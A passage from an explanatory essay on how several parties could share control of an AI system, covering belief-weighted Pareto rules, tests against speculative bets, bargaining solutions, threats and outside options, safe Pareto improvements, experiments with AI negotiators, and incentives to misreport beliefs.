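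If Alice and Bob replace the even split with the bet, Alice gains 10 if the cake is red and loses 20 if it is green, while Bob loses 20 if it is red and gains 10 if it is green. Together they lose 10 in either state, so no single set of probabilities can give both of them an expected gain. Gilboa and colleagues prove more generally that a plan fails the second condition exactly when the parties' utilities can be weighted so that the weighted total does not rise in any state.

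The **unanimity** test of Gayer and colleagues is stricter, because each party must also expect every other party to gain. The deal between Agnes and Barry passes, but a similar one between Ada and Babbage doesn't. Ada would have to work 16 hours a day for three years, and she thinks a 90% chance of success justifies it. Babbage is happy to invest, but he puts the chance at 30% and expects Ada to lose by the deal. It therefore fails the unanimity test, though it passes the no-betting test because both would expect to gain if they shared Ada's estimate.

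*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a real bet between two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and the Robert Wilson who wrote about syndicates. They disagreed about whether a pillow had a natural or an artificial filling. Each was 90% sure he was right, and they bet $100. To settle the bet they had to cut the pillow open, and the winner had to replace it for $50. Each expected to make $35, although together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

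Under their criterion, a plan is **belief-neutral inefficient** if the parties could improve on it no matter which party's beliefs, or which weighted average of the parties' beliefs, is used to judge everyone's outcome. The improvement may differ from one belief to another. A plan is belief-neutral efficient if the parties could not improve on it under any of these beliefs.

By Alice's beliefs, the cake bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour and draw lots, giving Alice the whole cake with probability 70% and splitting it evenly otherwise. That would still be worth 27 to Alice, but 6 to Bob. Similar improvements on the bet exist under every average of their beliefs, so the bet is inefficient, while the even split is efficient.

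The no-betting test blocks a move from the split to the bet, but it also blocks the reverse move, because both people prefer the bet. It therefore doesn't rank the split above the bet, and if an early draft of an agreement already contains a bet, the test gives the parties no reason to remove it. The criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues does give them a reason, but it was designed for a planner who knows that somebody's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside people who simply have different priors, which are the people Critch's theorem covers.

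A checker needs only the parties' utilities to test the second no-betting condition. Gayer and colleagues show that linear programming can find a suitable belief, or establish that there is none, in a reasonable time. The unanimity test also requires everyone's beliefs, which a system following the Pareto-optimal rule would already have.

The no-betting test has a loophole because it allows absurd hypothetical beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues point out that any bet will pass if someone adds an imaginary state in which the new plan brings everyone eternal bliss. People negotiating over a very powerful AI system could easily include such a state. *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) closes the loophole by requiring the hypothetical belief to match the parties' own probabilities wherever they all agree, so eternal bliss can't justify the plan if everyone thinks it is impossible. Qu's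 test is less strict than the unanimity test, which he fears would block enough trades to depress economic activity.

A series of amendments can also add up to a bet. In an example from Gayer and colleagues, two people would both want the first change if they shared a probability between 1/3 and 2/5, and the second if they shared one between 3/5 and 2/3. Each change passes the no-betting test, but together they are a pure bet that no single belief can justify. Gayer and colleagues prove that this can't happen when people start fully insured and only redistribute a fixed amount of wealth in each state. Sharing an AI system involves more than redistributing a fixed amount, so its owners should compare each amendment with the original agreement as well as with the latest version.

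### Averaging beliefs and values separately

These tests can approve or reject a proposed change, but a shared system must also choose among all its possible actions. The obvious method, averaging the parties' beliefs and utilities and then maximising expected utility, can choose an option that every party likes less than another. For the cake, the averaged belief is 50% red. The bet is then worth 15 to each person on average and the even split is worth 20, so the system splits the cake even though both people prefer the bet.

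Gilboa and colleagues recount that Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) found this conflict unavoidable in general. A group can't combine its members' probabilities and utilities separately while also satisfying the same axioms of rational choice as its members and respecting a mild unanimity condition.

Critch and Russell's rule respects unanimity but gives up the separation, since evidence for Alice's beliefs also increases the weight on her wishes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) gave up part of the unanimity condition instead. In their theorem, the group must follow a unanimous preference only if the members agree on the probabilities relevant to that choice. Under this weaker condition, the group must average both its members' beliefs and their utilities. Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake, so the system may disregard their shared preference for the bet.

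A shared system could start from a weighted average of the parties' priors and update that average by Bayes' rule, while keeping the weights on their utilities fixed. The party that predicted better would gain influence over the system's forecasts, but its wishes would get no extra weight. In the power-grid example, the system would rely almost entirely on the first company's forecast after a year but still give equal weight to what each company wanted. The disadvantage is that Alice and Bob would each expect only 20 from such a system, which may not be enough to make them share it.

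### Reasons to allow some bets

One argument for allowing bets is that adults should be free to make them. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) considers two investors who both know that they are trading purely because they disagree. He asks when society should stop them if the trade harms nobody else. He also asks why beliefs should justify a special policy when other influences on people's appetite for risk don't, and how an enforcement agency could distinguish a bet from hedging or useful research. A Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) article about his work adds that requiring dealers or regulators to work out each customer's motives would slow trading and make it harder for people to manage their risks.

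Enforcement is less of a problem for a shared system, because the parties state their beliefs and utilities, so anyone can calculate which parts of the policy depend on a disagreement. The argument from freedom is also weaker. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending people's right to bet on their own beliefs, but not defending a pension fund that bets with its members' money. A government that stakes influence over a shared system is in much the same position, since its citizens would bear any loss and most of them had no part in choosing its prior.

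Bets can also encourage people to gather information. In ordinary markets, traders have too little reason to investigate, because their trades reveal part of what they learn to everyone else for free. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that the hope of profiting from a disagreement gives them an extra reason. In a variation on the pillow story, one man thinks the filling is probably poisonous, and discovering this would be worth $100 to the public. The bet then has a positive total value under his belief and a negative one under the other man's, so the criterion does not classify the bet as good or bad. A party that could gain influence by predicting accidents correctly would likewise have a stronger reason to study what causes them.

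The most important argument for shared control is that bets can save agreements that would otherwise fail. How far this justifies the bets depends on what the parties would do without an agreement.

### A dial between the even split and the full bet

Alice and Bob don't have to choose between the full bet and none. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and, with probability *q*, gives all of it to whoever was right about the colour. Otherwise it splits the cake. By their own beliefs, each of them expects

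27*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 7*q*.

If both thought red and green equally likely, each would expect

15*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 5*q*.

| *q* | Each expects by own belief | Each expects if both think 50/50 | Loser's expectation once the colour is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2/7 | 22 | 18.6 | 14.3 |
| 4/7 | 24 | 17.1 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 27 | 15 | 0 |

Now suppose each of them could get 24 by going alone. An even split or a small bet won't persuade them to share, because they need 20 + 7*q* to be at least 24, so *q* must be at least 4/7. A larger *q* makes the deal look better to both of them, but they would already share at 4/7, and the loser ends up with less.

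Whether they should want this deal depends on why going alone is worth 24. If each could buy a separate robot certain to be worth 24, they would get 48 in total, but no division of the cake gives them more than 40. Under any single belief, at least one of them would therefore do better alone, and the bet would only lead them to accept a bad agreement.

But going alone might instead mean racing each other for the whole cake, with each of them 80% sure of winning. By each one's own beliefs, that is also worth 0.8 × 30 = 24. A deal with *q* = 0.6 is worth 24.2 to each by their own beliefs, so both prefer it to the race. If they thought that both the colour and the race were even chances, each would expect 17 from the deal and 15 from the race, so the deal passes the no-betting test. It also passes the unanimity test, because Alice expects Bob to get 9.8 from the deal and only 6 from the race,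 and Bob expects the same for her.

If a rule against bets prevented the deal, Alice and Bob would race, which is also a spurious agreement, with higher stakes than the deal. Two governments that each expect to win an arms race are in this position. Two companies that could each run a good system of their own may be closer to the case of the separate robots. The parties should therefore compare a proposed bet with what they would do without it, and check whether their estimates of that alternative also conflict.

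### What each option costs

The parties can exclude bets by fixing the weights on their utilities and letting the evidence change only the system's forecasts. Nobody then loses influence for having been wrong, but the agreement may fail if the parties are overconfident about how well they would do alone. Parties who agree about the facts may also still want to bet. In *Betting under Common Beliefs*, Beißner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026) study a group whose members all accept the same probabilities, but where one member distorts them when making decisions, for instance by giving too much weight to extreme gains and losses. They show that a Pareto-optimal plan can then include bets. They propose teaching that member statistics at the group's expense, which moves the group at least part of the way back to a plan without bets.

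**Capped weights.** The parties could follow the Pareto-optimal rule but limit how high any weight can rise. This is a clumsy way to control the stakes. The cake robot splits the cake as long as both weights are below 2/3, so a cap of 60% removes the bet and a cap of 70% leaves it unchanged. A cap adjusts the stakes more gradually when the parties are dividing something like money.

The agreement also has to specify what happens to evidence that arrives after a weight has reached the cap. Suppose the two power-grid companies limit the odds of control to 3 to 1, which the first company typically reaches after about 55 days. If the system ignores further evidence in the first company's favour, five days in a row without high demand will bring the companies back to about even. If the system keeps counting that evidence in the background, after a year it would take about 28 such days before the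 weights moved at all.

Another, less obvious drawback of a cap is that it protects the second company's forecast along with its interests, because the rule uses a single weight for a party's wishes and its beliefs. Even if the evidence discredited that forecast, it would keep a quarter of the weight.

**Guaranteed minimum shares.** The parties could instead limit what each can lose. If Alice and Bob guarantee the loser an expectation of at least 8 whatever the colour, then 20 − 20*q* must be at least 8, so *q* can't exceed 0.6. That still allows the deal that needed 4/7, but a guarantee above about 8.6 would rule it out. A guarantee is harder to write for a real system, because a party may also do badly through accidents unrelated to the bet.

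Blume and colleagues offer some evidence on how such limits compare by simulating an economy with two traders whose incomes move in opposite directions. The traders can insure each other, but they can also bet on whose income will be high. When one trader correctly put the probability at 50% and the other put it at 55%, unrestricted trading hurt the second trader as much as a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption. After 50 periods of typical losses, that trader would still blame bad luck and expect to prosper.

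They then looked for the worst outcome for either trader when both traders' beliefs and the true probability could each lie anywhere between 45% and 55%. Limiting each trader's debt to two years' average income improved that outcome by the equivalent of a permanent 20% rise in consumption. Allowing only ordinary loans, with no bets or insurance, improved it by 22%, and a 5% tax on trades improved it by about 14%. The tax only slows a trader's losses, whereas a debt limit caps them and lets the trader recover quickly.

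The best debt limit in the simulation was 36% of a year's income, slightly more than the 33% that traders with the same correct beliefs would borrow to insure each other. It therefore allowed enough borrowing for insurance and very little for betting. But when the traders' beliefs were within one percentage point of the truth, unrestricted trading was better than allowing only loans. These figures come from an invented economy in which nobody learns and restrictions can't discourage anyone from producing or taking part. Blume and colleagues consider the second assumption the most important limitation of their analysis. It matters even more for a shared AI system, where the main reason to allow bets is that some parties won't join without them.

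Betting fully, as the complete Pareto-optimal rule requires, gives the parties the best chance of finding a plan they all accept, but it also exposes them to the largest losses. It is reasonable when their disagreements are small or the alternative to agreement is very bad, but a smaller bet is often enough to reach agreement. The parties could start with fixed weights on their utilities and a shared forecast that they update. If one party would still rather go alone, they could add the smallest bet that changes its mind, after checking that the alternative to agreement is worse for everyone under at least one belief they could all hold. When Alice and Bob would otherwise race, that means setting *q* just above 4/7.

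## Setting the starting shares by bargaining

Once the parties decide how far to bet on their predictions, they must still decide how much the system will serve each of them at the start. Pareto optimality doesn't determine this, since even a robot that always gives the whole cake to the same person is Pareto-optimal. The parties need a second principle for choosing among the Pareto-optimal policies, and economists have proposed several since John Nash's first paper on bargaining in 1950.

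A *bargaining solution* is a function that chooses one pair of expected utilities from all the pairs the parties could reach together, given the pair they would get without a deal. Economists call this no-deal pair the disagreement point, and it consists of the parties' outside options.

### Three ways to share the gains

To keep bets out of the example, suppose Alice and Bob now agree about the cake's colour. Their payoffs, with Alice's first, are still (30, 0) if Alice gets the whole cake, (20, 20) if they split it and (0, 30) if Bob gets it all. The robot can choose between these options by lottery. Alice could get 15 on her own, perhaps because she already owns an older robot, while Bob would get nothing on his own.

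An even split would leave Alice only 5 better off than no deal, and Bob 20 better off, so Alice will probably ask for more than half. She can get more through a lottery between the even split and her getting the whole cake. Bob loses two units for each unit she gains this way, so if her expected payoff is *x*, his is 60 − 2*x*.

The **Nash solution** maximises the product of the two gains, here

(*x* − 15) × (60 − 2*x*).

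This is highest when Alice gets 22.5 and Bob gets 15. The **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** gives both people the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, here about 57%. Alice could gain at most 15, by getting the whole cake. Bob could gain at most 22.5, because beyond that Alice would do better alone. The **egalitarian solution** makes the two gains equal, at 10 each.

| Solution | Alice expects | Bob expects | Chance that Alice gets the whole cake |
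|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 22.5 | 15 | 25% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 23.6 | 12.9 | 36% |
| Egalitarian | 25 | 10 | 50% |

All three solutions are Pareto-optimal. They are also impartial, meaning that if Alice and Bob swapped positions, they would also swap results. The solutions differ in which other axioms they satisfy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) covers several of these axioms in an overview.

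Nash's distinctive axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that would not have been chosen does not change the solution. Suppose the robot can no longer give Bob more than half the cake. The Nash solution stays the same. But the most Bob could gain falls from 22.5 to 20, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (24, 12), which gives him less than before.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that axiom with one about improvements. If the parties find new options that raise what Bob can get at each level of utility for Alice, without raising the most she could get, Bob shouldn't end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose both outside options are 0 and the available plans are worth (30, 0), (15, 20) and (0, 20) to Alice and Bob. The Nash solution picks (15, 20). If the parties then discover a plan worth (28, 15), the Nash solution switches to it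 and Bob loses 5. A party that might lose in this way has a reason to obstruct the search for better joint plans. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same discovery moves the outcome from about (20, 13.3) to (24.5, 16.3), so both people gain.

The egalitarian solution satisfies both of these axioms but depends on the units people use to state their utilities. Alice could halve all her numbers without changing any choice she makes. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would then pick the same lottery as before. The egalitarian solution would give her 27 on her original scale and Bob only 6, because her stated gains would be half as large. The egalitarian solution therefore works only if the parties have a common scale for comparing their gains. No solution satisfies all of these axioms, since Nash proved that his solution is the only one that is Pareto-optimal, impartial, independent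 of units and independent of irrelevant alternatives.

### Why weights are not enough

The parties have to turn the chosen pair into instructions for the system. With a weight of 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob, giving her the whole cake scores 2/3 × 30 = 20, and so does splitting it or holding any lottery between the two. All three solutions therefore have the same weights. As before, any slight change in the weights would make the robot either always split the cake or always give Alice everything.

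The parties therefore have to write the lottery into the agreement along with the weights. A 25% chance of the whole cake gives the Nash solution, and a 50% chance gives the egalitarian one. Critch and Russell already assume that the system can draw such a lottery once, at the start. A party that negotiates hard over the weights but ignores the tie-breaking rule could lose 5 units, as Bob does when he gets 15 under the Nash solution instead of 20 under an even split.

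When the parties disagree about the facts, the same definitions apply to the payoff each party expects given its own beliefs. If Alice and Bob again hold opposite beliefs about the colour, the Nash solution is the full bet, which each expects to be worth 27, even though Alice could get 15 alone. A wide range of weights produces that bet, so they don't need to agree on exact weights. But part of the gain they are sharing exists only because their beliefs conflict. Parties who want to limit their bets should do so before they apply a bargaining solution.

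### Outside options and threats

Alice gets more than half the cake only because of her older robot. If neither of them could get anything alone, all three solutions would recommend the even split. Under the Nash solution, as long as the result lies between the even split and the whole cake, Alice expects

15 + *a*/2 − *b*/4,

where *a* is her outside option and *b* is Bob's.

Suppose she upgrades the older robot, so that *a* rises from 15 to 20. Her share rises from 22.5 to 25 and Bob's falls from 15 to 10. If the upgrade costs her 2, she gains 0.5 overall, but together she and Bob lose 4.5, and she never uses the robot. Similarly, two governments could each build an expensive separate system mainly to get better terms in a shared one.

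Alice can also gain by making Bob's outside option worse. If she can credibly threaten to do him 10 units of damage unless they reach a deal, *b* falls to −10 and she again gets 25. The threat can benefit her even if carrying it out would hurt her too. Under the Nash solution, it does so whenever carrying it out would hurt Bob more than twice as much as her. The egalitarian solution is even more vulnerable, because the threat only has to hurt Bob more than it hurts her. A rule that looks fair once the no-deal point is known can therefore reward people for changing that point.

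The usual bargaining solutions assume a constant disagreement point, but Critch points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the first post in his 2022 *«Boundaries» Sequence*, that what people get outside a negotiation depends on how they behave in it. For example, someone who is threatened in a business meeting may call the police instead of just going home. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. Critch argues that an outside option is meaningful only if a party has a protected place to walk away to.

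He calls whatever provides that protection a boundary, meaning a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, the fence around a yard, a firewall or a national border. To find a legitimate no-deal point, he proposes first asking whether each party already has a physical boundary strong enough to let it disengage and use its own resources. If not, he asks whether a social convention protects the boundary. If there is no convention either, he asks whether the parties would have agreed, before knowing what position they would be in, to respect each other's boundaries.

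In the cake example, Alice may count what she would get by staying at home with her older robot, but not what Bob would suffer if she broke into his workshop. This removes her reason to threaten him, but not her reason to upgrade the robot, because upgrading it crosses no one's boundary.

Critch presents the proposal as a research idea. It is hardest to apply when the stakes are highest. He notes that wars consist largely of violating existing boundaries and drawing new ones, so the parties may be fighting over the same boundaries that are meant to define their outside options. One reader objected that people drew many existing boundaries arbitrarily or wrongly. The proposal also has difficulty with separate AI systems, because a country that builds one on its own territory crosses no border, yet its neighbours cannot simply disengage if an accident or an attack by that system could harm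 everyone.

### Why bargaining fails when a deal exists

A bargaining solution assumes that the parties will reach some agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states so often fail to reach one. War destroys things, so there should always be a division that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each state 10. The first state therefore expects 50 from war and the second expects 30. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both.

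Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is private information that states have an incentive to misrepresent. A strong state would like to tell its rival how strong it is, but a weak state would also claim to be strong, so the rival can't rely on the claim. Proving the claim may also hurt the party that makes it. A company that shows how far ahead its AI research is may have to reveal the method that put it there.

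States may also be unable to commit to keeping a deal. A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years may attack now because its rival can't bind itself not to exploit that weakness later. A developer that expects to fall behind in AI has a similar reason to refuse a deal that votes, vetoes or keys can't enforce, since the deal would then depend on the leader's goodwill.

The third reason is that the stakes may be indivisible. Fearon found this the least convincing, since states can usually compensate each other in some other way. They can also use a lottery instead of dividing the stakes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who avoid the destruction of a war by instructing their delegates to allocate a territory by lottery, with the same odds the war would have had. The lottery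 still depends on commitment, because the loser has to accept the result.

Bargaining can also fail because each side overrates its chances. In the territorial dispute, suppose the first state is 80% sure that it would win and the second is 70% sure that *it* would. They expect 70 and 60 from war, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. In general, if each state is risk-neutral and the costs are fractions of the prize, a peaceful division exists only if

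(first state's confidence) + (second state's confidence) ≤ 1 + (total cost of war).

Fearon attributed such overconfidence to private information, because he thought rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. If Critch is right that people start from different priors, the overconfidence can persist even after the parties share all their evidence. They would then need either a deal that includes a bet or a way to cooperate without agreeing on who would have won.

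### Disagreement about what is fair

Parties who agree on all the numbers may still fail to reach a deal because they hold different principles of fairness. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes one side that considers the Nash solution fair and another that prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky. Each may then see an offer the other considers fair as exploitation. With the cake, Alice could insist on equal gains, which would give her 25, while Bob insists on the Nash solution, which would give him 15. Both principles are respectable, but Alice and Bob can't both get what they demand, because giving Alice 25 leaves only 10 for Bob.

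Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement* and tested how it affects AI agents trained separately by different developers. In one game, two agents get nothing unless they both choose the same one of two concerts. The first concert is worth 4 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the second is worth 2 to each. The first concert maximises the total payoff, the second maximises the worse-off agent's payoff, and a coin toss between the two concerts maximises the product of the agents' expected gains.

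The experiments used two learning methods to train agents in this game and in a more complicated one where agents collect coins on a grid. For comparison, they included the prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which have only one obvious form of cooperation. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in those two games. In the games with several fair outcomes, agents did slightly worse with an agent they hadn't trained with than with a training partner if both followed the same principle, and much worse if their principles differed. In the grid game, some agents mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

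Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable principles and let them switch when the other agent seemed to be following a different one. Coordination now failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either of two principles will end up following whichever one its partner prefers if the partner accepts only that one, so each developer has a reason to shorten its agent's list and hope that the other developer doesn't do the same. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead deliberate together about the axioms.

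The best time for people sharing a system to discuss the axioms is before anyone has worked out which axiom favours whom. The discussion is also easier when their positions are similar, because every impartial principle gives the same result in a symmetric problem.

### Improving the outcome without agreeing on shares

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a commitment that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining would otherwise have gone, so the parties don't need to agree on who would have won or what would have been fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain the idea with a version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and both suffer badly if both dare. If each player expects the other to swerve, neither finds a compromise attractive.

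The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices together, with binding commitments that turn each combination into real actions and payments:

| Choices | Original result | Result under the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

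Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves every incentive in the game, so a player who would have dared before should still dare now. If both dare, the agreement calls for a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real collision; otherwise both swerve. Each player's average payoff is then −2. To produce the (5, 3) result, the second player makes a concession he would never have made on his own, which gives payoffs of (8, 0), and the first player pays him 3.

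The method works only if players play the new game the same way as the old one. It can't just remove the penalty for a collision, because players would then dare more often. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, the players avoid the collision but give everything they save to an outside investor, who paid them in advance for the right to it. They lose as much as if they had collided, but they keep the investor's payment.

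DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who do have beliefs about each other and who submit programs that can read one another's code. In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting in one of three slots. One owner values the slots at 3, 1 and 1, and the other values them at 1, 3 and 1. Both get nothing if the assistants fail to agree, yet each assistant may hold out for its owner's favourite slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program add a renegotiation step, which moves the meeting to the third slot if the original demands clash. They prove that a player loses nothing by including this step, provided the player is sure that others won't punish it simply for being willing to renegotiate.

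Under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least their lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 instead of 0. In Alice and Bob's cake example, it is 0, because giving the whole cake to either of them is efficient and leaves the other with nothing, so the guarantee would not help.

When several safe improvements exist, choosing among them is another bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of seven sizes. In these games, allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common but tended to make the choice among them more contentious.

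A related method, the *surrogate goal*, reduces the harm from threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. Bob could make the agent object just as strongly to the rival burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but Bob suffers nothing if the rival carries out the threat. This works only if the rival believes that the agent treats the two threats alike.

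In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour in older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using 101 scenarios. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked well, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers that in a fresh context. The three-step procedure also had the smallest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The agents could only give in or refuse, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle a threat that allowed a counter-offer.

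### AI systems as negotiators

The parties might also have AI systems bargain for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated without consulting them. In the market whose trades people actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

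Anthropic also ran two markets in which it randomly assigned each person a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, to represent them. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the neutral midpoint. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the bundle Haiku obtained.

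These were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, but a gap that people don't notice matters more when the result is permanent. A small state with a weaker negotiating model could accept a poor starting weight and see no reason to complain until the system began to act on it. Using the same model on both sides would remove this particular disadvantage.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect in Project Deal, but a much larger experiment found that negotiating style matters. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, then ran about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental and a job. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed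 more. The results may differ partly because Project Deal had only 69 participants, too few to detect any but fairly large effects. The two experiments also used different models.

In a separate part of the competition, 259 people held 1,550 negotiations with the agents. Their ratings of the experience correlated moderately (0.54) with AI agents' ratings. But *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, since some studies find that people and AI systems negotiate alike and others find important differences.

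Bargainers can reach similar total gains despite such differences. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, where each person privately valued the colours differently. Language models and a program written specifically for the game then played from the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o captured 62%. Across all versions, the specialised program captured 74–80%.

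People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The specialised program asked for more than it offered, and its proposals were often refused. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher opponent might exploit a model that concedes so readily, but they couldn't measure how much it would take because they never mixed people and AI systems in one group.

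Knowing what the other side wants doesn't necessarily help an AI negotiator. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents what their partners valued. The agents represented this information accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements, and requiring agents to name what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the agreements more efficient.

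In a negotiation over starting shares, whoever spoke first could influence control of the system for as long as the agreement lasted. A bargaining solution calculated from the parties' utilities and outside options doesn't depend on the order of offers. AI systems could calculate it and let each party check how the result changes under a different axiom or no-deal point, without negotiating for anyone. The parties would still have to supply the numbers, and Alice could raise her share under the egalitarian solution from 25 to 27 by halving the numbers she reports.

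## Getting truthful beliefs and preferences into the system

The Pareto-optimal rule needs each party's probabilities for everything the system might observe and its utilities for every possible outcome. The system has to rely on each party's report of these numbers or infer them from the party's behavior. A party that understands the rule can often gain by misrepresenting its beliefs or preferences.

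### A lie about the cake

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot is again about to see the cake, and the two start with equal weights. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If both report these beliefs, each expects 27 from the resulting bet. But suppose Alice says that red and green are equally likely.

- If the cake is red, Alice's weight times her stated probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Her new weight is 0.25/0.30, or 83%. This is above 2/3, so the robot still gives her the whole cake.
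- If the cake is green, the products are 0.25 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Bob. Her new weight is 0.25/0.70, or 36%. This is just above 1/3, so the robot splits the cake. If she had told the truth, her weight would have been 10% and Bob would have got everything.

Alice still believes the cake is probably red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob gets nothing if it is red and half if it is green, so by his own belief he expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than an even split would give him. Alice doesn't have to choose her lie carefully, because any stated probability of red between 20% and 55% has the same effect. The theorem assumes that their true beliefs are common knowledge, in which case Bob would know she was lying, but in practice he may know only what she tells him about her beliefs.

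Bob can tell the same lie. Each cell gives Alice's expectation and then Bob's, by their true beliefs:

| | Bob is honest | Bob says 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice says 50/50 | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each expects 2 more from lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, the robot detects no disagreement and splits the cake. Someone who distrusts such bets might welcome the split, but if Alice and Bob could each get 24 on their own, they would have accepted the honest deal and will refuse this one.

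A party can also gain by lying when the system's choice changes smoothly with the weights. If Alice and Bob divide $100, both have logarithmic utilities, and Bob is honest, Alice does best by reporting a 63% probability of red. Bob gives red so little probability that she still gets most of the money if the outcome is red, and she loses less if it is green than she would by reporting a higher figure.

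Parties can lie about their outside options too. Critch expects Alice to exaggerate hers so that Bob will "sweeten the deal". Under the Nash solution, Alice would get a larger share by upgrading her older robot, and she can get the same share without the cost by falsely claiming to have upgraded it.

### Limits on honest reporting

Two older theorems suggest that no rule will remove the problem entirely. Suppose Bob owns the robot's next free hour and Alice wants to buy it. Each values it at between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved one of the theorems in 1983: no procedure can complete every sale that would benefit both people if they take part voluntarily, have no reason to lie and receive no outside subsidy. In this example, the best procedure completes the sale only when Alice's value is at least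 $25 above Bob's. If she values the hour at $60 and he values it at $40, they miss a gain of $20. Parties with private outside options face much the same difficulty, so some worthwhile agreements will fail even under the best procedure.

Voting doesn't require money, but it can give voters a reason to lie about their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is true of every voting rule that can produce at least three outcomes and lets voters rank them in any order, unless one voter dictates the result.

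Neither theorem covers parties who disagree about the facts. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) asked which rules make honest reporting each party's best strategy when parties report both their probabilities and their values. They also required a rule to choose any plan that was everyone's favourite. When every plan is feasible, a rule that meets both conditions must give some party its favourite outcome in each state of the world. Which party that is in each state may depend on the beliefs the parties report.

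Such a rule could settle the cake bet. For example, the robot could plan to give the cake to Alice if it is green and to Bob if it is red, and reverse this plan if both ask it to. Neither could gain by lying about whether they wanted the swap. But the rule could never compromise by splitting the cake between two people who each want all of it. The theorem also implies that no such rule can treat all the parties alike. These conclusions hold for rules that must handle any preferences. If everybody already knows that Alice and Bob both want as much cake as possible, the robot can always split it, and neither can gain by lying because the robot ignores what they say.

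### Partial remedies

A *scoring rule* scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, so that an honest forecast has the highest expected score. The Pareto-optimal rule already contains one, since a party that wanted only to maximize its expected log-odds of control would report honestly. But Alice wants cake rather than control, so she may not have that incentive. If the cake is red, a weight of 90% gets her no more of it than a weight of 83%.

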